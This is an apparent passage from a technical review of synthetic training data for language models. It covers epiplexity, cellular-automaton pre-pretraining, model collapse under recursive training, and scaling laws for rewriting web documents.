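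*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) also shows that coverage matters. It studies classifiers that choose between two labels, assuming that the synthetic examples are labeled as reliably as the real ones. If no kind of case is more than three times as common in reality as in the synthetic data, for example, the classifier's avoidable error on real cases is at most three times its avoidable error on synthetic ones. Without such coverage, there may be no guarantee. Using 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs, the researchers deliberately built a classifier that was wrong on 99.25% of the real images but on at most 0.5% of the generated ones. Among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, however, those that did better on generated images tended to do better on real ones.

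A generator's knowledge is also worth less to a larger student, which can learn more on its own. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model paraphrase web text for students with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Under their fitted law, even unlimited paraphrases have limited value. With 20 original tokens per parameter, they would be worth about 18 times the original text to a student with 50 million parameters, but only about 0.7 times to one with 600 million. The limit for simply repeating the original text also fell, from about 11 times to 4, so the generator's limited knowledge is probably only part of the explanation.

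### Measurements and verifiers

If S is a signal from outside the corpus, such as a laboratory measurement, the information available to the model becomes:

I(X; D, S) = I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

Li and colleagues argue that synthetic data can add to what the corpus contains only through the last term, which can be small. A pass-or-fail verdict contains at most 1 bit, and if only one attempt in a hundred passes, it contains about 0.08 bits on average.

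The verifier also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to decide whether answers followed a user's instructions, but gave it no external list of the requirements. They then retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each time, until it rejected nearly all of them.

Li and colleagues also count proof checkers as outside signals. But if the axioms and rules of proof are already in the corpus, they determine every verdict, so I(X; S | D) is zero. A learner with unlimited computation would gain nothing from the checker. Real models can still benefit because they have to work out the proofs, but that gain comes from computation.

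### The rules of chess and the best move

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine the best move or moves in every position. With unlimited time, a program could find them by following every line of play to the end. In Shannon's information theory, someone who knows the rules therefore has no uncertainty about the best moves. In practice, no person or computer can finish the search, so someone who knows only the rules is still unsure what to play.

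The rules of a board game imply everything in a set of positions labelled with the results of long searches. But a model trained on that set gets the results without repeating the searches, and can learn patterns that apply to other positions. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess and other board games. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, yet training produced superhuman play and a network that takes megabytes to store.

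### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of information, called epiplexity, that takes the learner's limited computation into account. It treats learning as compression. A program that predicts the data makes it possible to store the data in fewer bits, but the program itself also takes up space. The best program is the one with the smallest total that runs within a time limit T:

P\* = the program P that minimises length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

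epiplexity: S_T(X) = length(P\*)

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)]

Here X is the dataset, P(X) is the probability the program assigns to it, and E is the average over datasets from the same source. Epiplexity is the amount of structure the learner can find, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to the learner.

Suppose four programs can predict the output of a complicated simulation:

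| Program | Length (bits) | Bits still needed for the data | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts how common each symbol is | 1,000 | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Uses the main patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Uses many rare patterns too | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Repeats the simulation exactly, but exceeds the time limit | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Within the time limit, the second program gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. With no time limit, the exact simulation would give the smallest total, and the epiplexity would be 5,000 bits. A learner with less computation may therefore have more to learn from the same data, because it needs shortcuts.

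Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training. They record the loss on each new batch before the model trains on it, then add up how far those losses lie above the final loss. For example, if the loss averages 5, 4 and 3 nats over three successive blocks of 1 million tokens and ends at 3, the estimate is:

(2 + 1 + 0) × 1 million = 3 million nats, or about 4.3 million bits

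The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. This estimate is not rigorous. A more careful method trains a student on samples from a teacher and adds up the KL divergence between them, but it is usually 2 to 10 times slower. The first method's estimates tend to be several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

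The same area follows from the Chinchilla formula. With ample compute and D tokens of text, it is:

epiplexity ≈ B × D^(1−β) × β/(1 − β)

The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted imply that 1 trillion tokens contain about 49 billion nats of learnable structure, or roughly 9 gigabytes. This is about 0.05 nats per token, compared with an irreducible loss of 1.82 nats per token. Ten times as much text would contain about 4.3 times as much structure.

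### Creating structure by computation

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity to resolve three apparent paradoxes. In classical information theory, a fixed calculation cannot add information, the order of the data does not matter, and a model can at best match the process that produced its data. The experiment with missing table entries, described earlier, contradicts the last claim for learners with limited computation.

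For the first paradox, they used elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A language model saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The results depended on the rule:

- Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, and the model quickly learned to predict them.
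- Rule 30 produces output that looks random, and the loss did not fall.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and the loss kept falling as compute increased.

Only rule 54 gave high epiplexity. The rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, so computation alone does not ensure that the data they generate contains anything to learn.

With rule 54, more compute eventually made the learned program simpler. At smaller compute budgets, a model that wrote out the intermediate rows did worse than one that predicted the final row directly. Beyond a certain budget it suddenly did better, and its epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think it had learned to apply the rule step by step, as the exact simulation in the table above does.

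One experiment tested the effect of order with records of chess games. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final position, which follows easily from them. The other put the final position first, so the model had to work out which moves might have led to it. This second version was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training on chess tasks, models trained on either version solved puzzles about equally well, but the model that had seen the final position first judged more accurately which side was ahead.

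Finzi and colleagues stress that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on a particular task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, and that structure may be irrelevant to the task. For example, learning how patterns collide under rule 54 might not help a model read a contract.

### Can automata help a model learn language?

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether data with no human content could prepare a model for human text. The automata ran on a 12 × 12 grid of cells, each with one of ten values. A small neural network with random parameters set the update rule, and every training sequence used a different network. To predict the next grid, the model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids. Lee and colleagues also removed sequences that were too easy to compress.

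Researchers trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens generated by automata, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. In the main comparisons, perplexity was 4–6% lower than without the automaton data, a reduction in loss of about 0.04 to 0.06 nats. The models also matched the final perplexity of those trained without automaton data while using 1.3 to 1.6 times less data. In one test, the 164 million automaton tokens helped more than first training on 1.6 billion tokens of human text. Improvements on reasoning benchmarks were mixed. On school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

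Most of the benefit seemed to come from the attention layers. Resetting them before the language stage hurt performance the most, which supports the idea that the model had learned a general method for finding rules in its context.

However, much of the original gain was available without automaton data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Stern and colleagues then gave the parameters that represent tokens smaller random starting values, with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 1. The model without automata improved by 9.0%, and the difference between the two methods disappeared, though they did not retune the amount of automaton data for the new setting.

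They also found that restarting the optimiser, the program that updates the parameters, between two stages of human text worsened the final loss. Earlier studies had restarted it in their comparisons, which may help explain why automata seemed to prepare models better than human text did.

When text was very scarce, at 50 million or 100 million tokens, adding an automaton stage still helped a 336-million-parameter model, even with the best starting values. The gain disappeared by 1 billion tokens. Training on sequences of matched brackets had a similar effect. Since neither dataset contains any facts about human language, these gains must come from general patterns or methods that the model learned before training on text.

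The extra stage also used extra compute. When Stern and colleagues held total compute constant at 10¹⁸ operations, more passes over 100 million tokens of text always gave a lower loss than using part of that compute for synthetic data. This was enough for only about three passes with the model sizes they chose, so repetition was still very useful. They did not test whether automata help after repetition stops helping, which is the case that matters for the finite-data limit. In a separate test with plentiful text, an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing from either kind of synthetic data.

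The models also lost much of what they had learned. Their predictions of the automata began to worsen as soon as the language stage started. Mixing the automata into every batch prevented this but did not reliably improve predictions of human text.

### Where does the new content come from?

A developer can apply the same question to any synthetic dataset: where does the new information or computation come from?

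| Dataset | Possible source of gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A large model's explanations of a small set of legal documents | What the large model learned from other legal texts | It may invent cases or omit common ones |
| Suggested recipes for a new alloy, with the measured strength of each | The measurements | They may cover too few alloys |
| Solutions to number puzzles, found by a long search | The computation in the search | The solutions may follow a pattern that does not apply elsewhere |
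| The same articles with words replaced from a list of synonyms | The list of synonyms | The student may already know them |

Identifying a source shows that a gain is possible, but not that it will be worth the compute. To test that, a developer can train one model with the synthetic data and another on the human text alone, using the same total compute and tuning each model's settings separately. If the generator used a lot of compute, that should count towards the total too.

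## When does training on generated data make models worse?

Retraining a model on generated text cannot add information about the world, but it can make the model lose some. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) studies model collapse, the damage that builds up when each model trains on the previous model's output. In early collapse, rare cases start to disappear. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

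### A shrinking bell curve

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is about the simplest possible generator, with only a mean and a variance to learn. Suppose the real data has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A program fits a normal distribution to 100 samples of the real data, then repeatedly draws 100 samples from the latest fit and fits a new distribution to them, so only the first fit uses real data.

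Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples always lie closer to their own mean, in this sense, than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance = 0.99 × old variance

after 100 generations: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the formula and keeps the expected variance at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in a single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Sampling error typically moves the variance up or down by about 14% per generation, and a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the starting value. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance left with the corrected formula and about 13% with maximum likelihood. The averages are higher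 because a few runs have unusually large variances.

The mean also drifts, because every fit adds a new sampling error to the previous ones. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this drift, not the vanishing tails, is why the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit in the theorem.

Larger samples slow the process. The expected variance under maximum likelihood halves in about 69 generations with 100 samples, but in about 690,000 with a million. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise concluded that simple distributions collapse slowly when there are many samples.

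Rare events can disappear long before total collapse. An event with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million samples. If the next generator copies the observed frequencies exactly, it gives the missing event a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. If every generation copied the last this way, only one outcome would eventually remain. For a dataset as large as all public text, however, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

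### A language model trained on its own output

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. For each 64-token block of the training text, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the cycle for several generations. They ran each experiment five times.

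In one version of the experiment, the models trained for five epochs and saw no original data after the first generation. The paper gives the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues read a chart from an earlier version of the paper as showing that perplexity rose, partly recovered and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That is an increase in loss of about 0.12 to 0.41 nats. In another version of the experiment, the models trained for ten epochs and each generation's data included a random 10% of the original examples, and performance fell only slightly.

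The later models' writing was clearly worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the original model continued with church architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and it doubled the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities, so it leaves out unusual text even when the model has learned the right probabilities. The prompts came from real articles, though, which may have limited the drift.

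### A limit set by the generator

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out what missing rare cases do to a scaling law. They started from Hutter's model of separate facts, in which the i-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+a). Suppose a generator produces only the k most common facts. A student that trains on T generated examples and then faces real ones has this error, leaving out constant factors:

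error ≈ 1/T^(a/(1+a)) + 1/k^a

More generated data reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged, because the student never sees the missing facts. If a = 1 and the generator knows 100 facts, the missing ones make up about 0.6% of real examples:

| Training examples | Error after real data | Error after generated data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 0.6% |

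At first, generated examples are as good as real ones. Beyond about 10,000, they add very little.

A generator can miss rare facts because its sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens or because its own training data was too small. If the generator learned from T₀ real examples, the second term becomes 1/T₀^(a/(1+a)), which is roughly the generator's own error. With unlimited generated data, the student's error can then fall to the generator's level but no lower. Each further generation of models adds another term of the same size. The learner in this theory only memorises, so the theory leaves out gains like those from self-distillation.

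Generated data can still help a student model that has little real data. In the example above, a student with 100 real examples could reduce its error from 7% to below 1% by using the generator. But the generator must have learned from more real examples than the student has.

Mixing in real data eventually removes the plateau in this model. After enough training, the student's error depends only on the number of real examples, so the generated ones neither help nor hurt. The plateau lasts longer when the share of real data is smaller.

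To test the theory, Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. They gave the model the first 96 tokens of each passage, had it generate the last 32, and trained the next model on those endings. The first generated dataset was useful but limited, and the second was much less useful. Including a random 2% of the original data at every stage greatly reduced the damage.

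### How much bad data does it take?

In Hutter's model, each fact has one right answer, and the generator's only fault is that it leaves some facts out. A generator that gives wrong answers causes a problem that is harder to fix. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem using linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of several inputs. Suppose the correct formula is y = 2x, but a generator has learned y = 3x. If 10% of the examples come from the generator, the best single fit is about y = 2.1x, a tenth of the way from the correct slope to the wrong one. Adding more examples in the same proportions does not bring the fit closer to the correct formula.

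For a large dataset, the general result is:

test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs, σ² is the random noise in the labels, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the generator's answers are from the correct ones. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, while the second does not.

The preprint gives 1% as an example of a synthetic share that can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with 0.1%. Any constant share leaves some permanent error, so neither figure is a threshold, but the error can be tiny. With 100 inputs and both σ² and c² equal to 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of 0.0001, which matches the ordinary sampling error only at 1 million examples. A share of 10% adds 0.01, which matches the sampling error at 10,000 examples.

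The result also assumes that the generator's mistakes stay equally bad as the dataset grows. If better generators reduce c², the limit falls too. The same formula would apply to human data with systematic errors, since the derivation requires only that some examples follow the wrong rule.

Dohmatob and colleagues found partial support in an experiment with language models. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on simple children's stories, used it to generate more, and trained new models on mixtures of both. Even moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement in loss. The researchers expected the curves to flatten eventually but did not report a plateau. In a separate test with only generated text, deeper models did better below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

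### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had made collapse likely by discarding the old data at each generation. They compared this with keeping all the old data and adding each new batch of generated data.

In linear regression, the difference is easy to calculate. Every generation introduces fresh random errors into its labels. If the latest batch replaces all earlier data, those errors affect the next model in full, and the test error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If all the data stays, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it enters. Its effect on the fitted parameters is therefore i times smaller, and its effect on the squared error is i² times smaller:

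error relative to the first model = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In an intermediate case, each model trains on a larger dataset than the last, but all of it comes from the previous model. The error then grows without limit, but slowly:

| Generation | Latest batch replaces all data | Larger datasets, all generated | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
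| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the real data stops the error from growing indefinitely, but the error is still higher than the first model's. In this calculation, a developer would therefore do best to add no generated data.

Language models gave a more favourable result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic. Each model generated a new collection of the same size for its successor. The table gives the test loss in nats:

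| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The loss fell when the researchers kept the data, but the fourth model also trained on four times as many tokens as the first. Another of their experiments suggests that the extra training explains much of the gain. With a fifth of the stories, one pass gave a loss of 2.56, and keeping the data for four generations reduced it to 2.28. Training the first model for three passes over the original stories gave 1.99, even though it trained less than the fourth-generation model.

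Generated data also lowered the loss with the three-pass recipe, from 1.99 to 1.87. That fourth model processed as many tokens as it would have in twelve passes over the original stories, but the researchers did not report a twelve-pass run for comparison. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the generated text and how much from longer training.

Keeping the original data did not fully protect rare features in images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error still grew, though much more slowly than when generated images replaced the earlier data. The generated faces still varied in major ways, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

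### What counts as collapse?

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some definitions require the error to rise catastrophically or without limit, while others count any increase. Still others concern lost variety, missing rare cases, invented content or a changed scaling law.

As a result, researchers can agree on a measurement and disagree on whether a model has collapsed. In one study of an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Its researchers called this collapse because the output had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the same chart as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. The two regression results above are likewise compatible, because a share of synthetic data can leave an error that is permanent but bounded.

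*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a definition of collapse that compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. This is a sensible test of whether generated data is as good as human data, but a developer who has run out of human text can't train the second model. A model trained on a mixture of human and generated data could count as collapsed under this definition and still be the best one the developer can train.

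### Which experiments resemble practice?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that experiments should reflect how developers train large models. Developers keep their human text from one generation of models to the next and add generated text to it. Their datasets have also grown, and their filters have improved. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in loss. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but cannot say how many or how quickly.

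The formula for accumulating data does not exactly describe practice either. Developers usually train on a selection from the available text, and the human share of that text may keep falling. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the loss appears to stabilise when models train on such samples, but no proof covers this case. Some proofs for accumulating data also assume that synthetic data production does not accelerate too quickly.

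In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with about 1 billion parameters in six stages. At each stage, the newest model rewrote the whole previous dataset, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%. The work appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, according to Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*.

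With Wikipedia text, a Llama model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 58.5% to 45.7%, and its score on a grammar test fell from 75.1% to 63.3%. But its recall of facts from the training text rose from 64.0% to 69.2%. Repeated fine-tuning may also have contributed to the two declines.

The researchers then changed the loss function so that training ignored any token to which the model already gave a probability above 0.9. Models tend to be especially confident about their own output, so this reduces its influence. On questions about the first batch of text, which the models had rewritten at every stage, the change delayed the drop below 75% accuracy by a factor of 2.3. Averaged over all three tests, however, scores fell about as much with the new method as with ordinary training. The new method started 1.9 points ahead and finished 1.7 points ahead.

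This experiment realistically adds new human text while the human share falls, but overwriting the old text is unrealistic because developers can keep copies. The setup better represents a web where machine-written versions gradually replace the originals and nobody has an archive.

Theoretical work suggests that even a little outside data can prevent collapse, the most extreme outcome. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes a study in *Physical Review Letters* of exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models. Training these models by maximum likelihood only on their own output always led to collapse. Adding one outside data point prevented it, even with unlimited generated data. The model may still become inaccurate, because a single point contains almost no information about rare cases. The researchers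 have not yet tested the idea on large neural networks.

The number of generators may also matter. Most experiments use one model and its descendants, while the web contains text from many models. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that training on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than training on many. Different generators may miss different rare cases, but mixing their text cannot restore a case that they all miss.

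Developers who generate their own training data can keep human documents separate, set the synthetic share and use a verifier to reject mistakes. Developers who collect text from the web often cannot tell which documents a model wrote, so they cannot reliably measure the synthetic share, which the formulas depend on.

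## How far does rewriting human text lower the loss?

Developers who add generated text to pretraining data often use rewrites of human documents. Each rewrite has a human source, so this method should lose fewer rare subjects than letting a model write freely. It also gives the student model new wording instead of exact repeats.

### What a rewrite looks like

Maini and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, in *Rephrasing the Web*. Qin and colleagues credit it with making pretraining about three times faster. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) adapted the method's prompts, one for producing a Wikipedia-style article and another for producing questions and answers.

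One of their sample documents is a shop's page for an intercooler, a part that cools the air entering a Porsche's engine. The three versions describe how to fit it as follows:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original web page | "Bolts in stock location with minor modifications" |
| Encyclopaedia style | "designed to bolt into the stock location with minimal modifications" |
| Questions and answers | "Where will the bolts for the cooler be installed?", followed by the original wording as the answer |

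The encyclopaedia-style rewrite turns fragments into full sentences and drops the repeated page headings. The question-and-answer rewrite mistakes the verb "bolts" for a noun. It also describes the stock part as having 100% more cooling area than itself. Rewriters can therefore introduce errors even when the prompt contains the correct information.

### How much of the text should be rewrites?

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered web pages, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the synthetic text. Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on the web pages. But with larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone.

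A finer search for the best share of rewrites used about 400 of the models. The best share was about 30% at every scale for encyclopaedia-style rewrites. For question-and-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50% to 30% as the models and datasets grew. These figures are approximate because the search tested 20% and 50% but no shares in between.

Kang and colleagues also tested synthetic textbooks, which Microsoft pioneered with its Phi models. The generator turned a web page into an outline for a ten-chapter book, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. Training only on these textbooks gave a clearly higher loss than training on web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks gave a lower loss than web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage seemed to shrink as models grew. The textbooks were based much less closely on human text than the rewrites were, which may be why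 they worked less well.

None of these runs repeated any text, so they show how to mix rewrites with plentiful human text but don't show what to do when human text runs out. Every mixture had a lower fitted irreducible loss than web pages alone, but that loss is an extrapolation, and unfiltered web pages are an easy baseline to beat.

Training on generated text also has diminishing returns. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Zeyu Qin and others. In that study, a 123-billion-parameter model generated mathematical text from web documents, and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters then continued their training on it. Their improvement levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and larger models needed fewer tokens to reach their best performance.

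### Many rewrites of each document

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested the finite-data limit more directly in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They used a fixed set of 164,000 web documents (200 million tokens) and measured the loss on other documents from the same source. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a much stronger model than the ones they trained, rewrite each document up to 32 times. For each number of rewrites, they tuned the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs and share of synthetic text.

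The best model with 300 million parameters trained on human text alone had a loss of 3.55. Adding rewrites of each document lowered the loss steadily, but it levelled off at about 3.41 with 32 rewrites per document.

To convert this into data efficiency, they used the curve for the standard recipe from their earlier work on unlimited compute:

L = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23

D is in billions of tokens. The standard recipe would need about 345 million tokens to reach a loss of 3.55 and about 507 million to reach 3.41, which is about 1.5 times as many (1.48 when calculated from the unrounded losses).

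Kim and colleagues improved on this by making longer documents, which they call megadocs. One method joins all the rewrites of a document and puts the original at the end. The other cuts the original into pieces and, at each break, inserts a generated explanation of how the next part follows from the text before it.

| Synthetic text, with 32 generations per document | Loss (nats) | Data efficiency |
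|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 1 |
| Separate rewrites | 3.41 | 1.48 |
| Rewrites joined to the original | about 3.37 | 1.64 |
| Original with inserted explanations | about 3.34 | 1.80 |

The last two losses follow from the reported data efficiencies. The three methods raised average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by 5%, 6% and 9%, respectively.

Putting the original document after its rewrites worked better than putting it before them. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from predicting a detailed document from its simpler rewrites than from the reverse. This resembles the chess experiment in which models learned more when they saw the final position before the moves.

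The advantage of megadocs grew with the number of generations, mainly because they allowed longer training. At 32 generations, the best number of passes over the human text rose from 16 to 32 and the best synthetic share rose from 75% to 90%, so the models could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting. With the settings that suited separate rewrites, megadocs still helped, but their advantage stopped growing.

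Rewrites also lowered the loss of ensembles. The loss of an ensemble of ordinary models approached a limit of 3.31 as models were added, and an ensemble of self-distilled models did no better, at 3.32. Training the models with rewrites lowered the limit by at least 0.12. The rewrites therefore gave a benefit that combining models trained on the same human text did not. They may have helped the models learn more from the same content, or they may have passed on knowledge that Llama had learned from other text.

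### A scaling law for rewriting

Roberts and colleagues developed a scaling law that includes the share of rewrites and the cost of producing them. It predicts loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss on a text in bits divided by the text's length in bytes. Unlike loss per token, bits per byte can be compared across models with different tokenizers.

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the same as in the Chinchilla law, where D is the total number of training tokens. R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of unique human tokens.

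E(R) is the irreducible loss, which now depends on the share of rewrites. An unlimited model with unlimited data would copy its training mixture exactly, so its remaining loss depends on how well the mixture matches the test text. Roberts and colleagues simplify the problem by dividing the test text into two parts. Human training text covers one part better, and rewrites assign it only ρ_n times as much probability. Rewrites cover the other part better, and human training text assigns it only ρ_s times as much. This gives:

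E(R) = E₀ − λ_n ln[1 − (1 − ρ_n)R] − λ_s ln[ρ_s + (1 − ρ_s)R]

The constants λ_n and λ_s set the weight of each part. As the share of rewrites rises, the first logarithm adds a growing cost for having less human text, and the second adds a shrinking cost for having too few rewrites. With the constants fitted to their main experiment, the law gives:

| Share of rewrites | Cost of less human text | Cost of too few rewrites | E(R), bits per byte |
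|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.104 | 0.806 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.730 |
| 33% | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.723 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.725 |
| 100% | 0.089 | 0 | 0.790 |

E(R) is lowest at about 33%, but the first 10% of rewrites provide more than nine-tenths of the benefit.

The benefit depends on the test text. If the test text came from the same source as the human training text, E(R) would be lowest with no rewrites, because the best mixture would be the human text itself. In this experiment, the human training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, while the test, Paloma, averages the loss over 16 sources that include encyclopaedia articles, forum posts, tweets and program code.

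The last term, F, penalises repeated human text:

F = P × (1 − R)^s × [(1 − R)D/T − 1]

The bracketed expression is the number of extra passes over the human text, and F is zero if there are none. Roberts and colleagues took this penalty from Lovelace and colleagues and added the factor (1 − R)^s, so that repeats do less harm when rewrites come between them.

The law assumes that rewrites change the limit the loss approaches, but not how quickly the loss approaches it as models and data grow. Statistical tests rejected this as an exact rule. The best number of training tokens varied by up to 20% between different shares of rewrites, but ignoring that variation raised the loss by no more than 0.0015.

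### Paying for the rewrites

For each rewritten token, a rewriter with N_r parameters uses about 2 × N_r operations to read the source and another 2 × N_r to write the new text. The total compute is therefore:

C = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

The predicted best share of rewritten text rises from under 10% at a training budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²², because generating the rewrites takes up a smaller fraction of a larger budget. The main experiment used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, as the rewriter. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best model has about 550 million parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens. Generating 32% of those tokens as rewrites would add about 66% to the compute. At 10²² operations, the best model has 22 billion parameters, and the same share adds less than 2%.

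The calculation leaves out the compute used to train SmolLM2, about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, or 11 times as many as the largest run used. This omission is reasonable if the rewriter already exists, but not if a developer has to build one.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations and used it to forecast runs 33 times larger. They then trained four models with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each:

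| Share of rewrites | Loss on Paloma (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 |
| 32% | 0.983 |
| 50% | 0.988 |
| 100% | 1.052 |

The predicted share, 32%, gave the lowest loss, which was within 1.1% of the forecast. This is good evidence that a mixture beats either kind of text alone. It is weaker evidence that 32% is the best share, because 50% gave almost as low a loss and the experiment included no model of this size with a share between 0% and 32%.

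The best share also depends on the task and on the human text. For mathematics and code, the best share under the law was 100% rewrites. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a web collection that gave lower losses without rewrites, the estimated best share fell to about 8%. The gain fell from about 0.08 to 0.006, so rewriting may help much less when the human text is already well chosen.

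### Can a model beat its rewriter?

With 32% rewrites, the 22-billion-parameter model predicted text better than SmolLM2's instruction-tuned version on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, including Wikipedia, news and several collections of web pages. SmolLM2 had trained on 11 trillion tokens, 145 times as many, and its average loss was slightly lower, at 0.972 against 0.983.

The student succeeded in large part because it had 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2. The model trained without rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on six sources, so training on rewrites added only four more.

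The result of 10 out of 16 also depended partly on which version of SmolLM2 the student was compared with. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, had made SmolLM2 worse at predicting all 16 sources. Compared with the version from before instruction tuning, the student with 32% rewrites was better on only two collections of Wikipedia articles and one of news. A student can therefore surpass its rewriter on some kinds of text, but less often than 10 out of 16 suggests.

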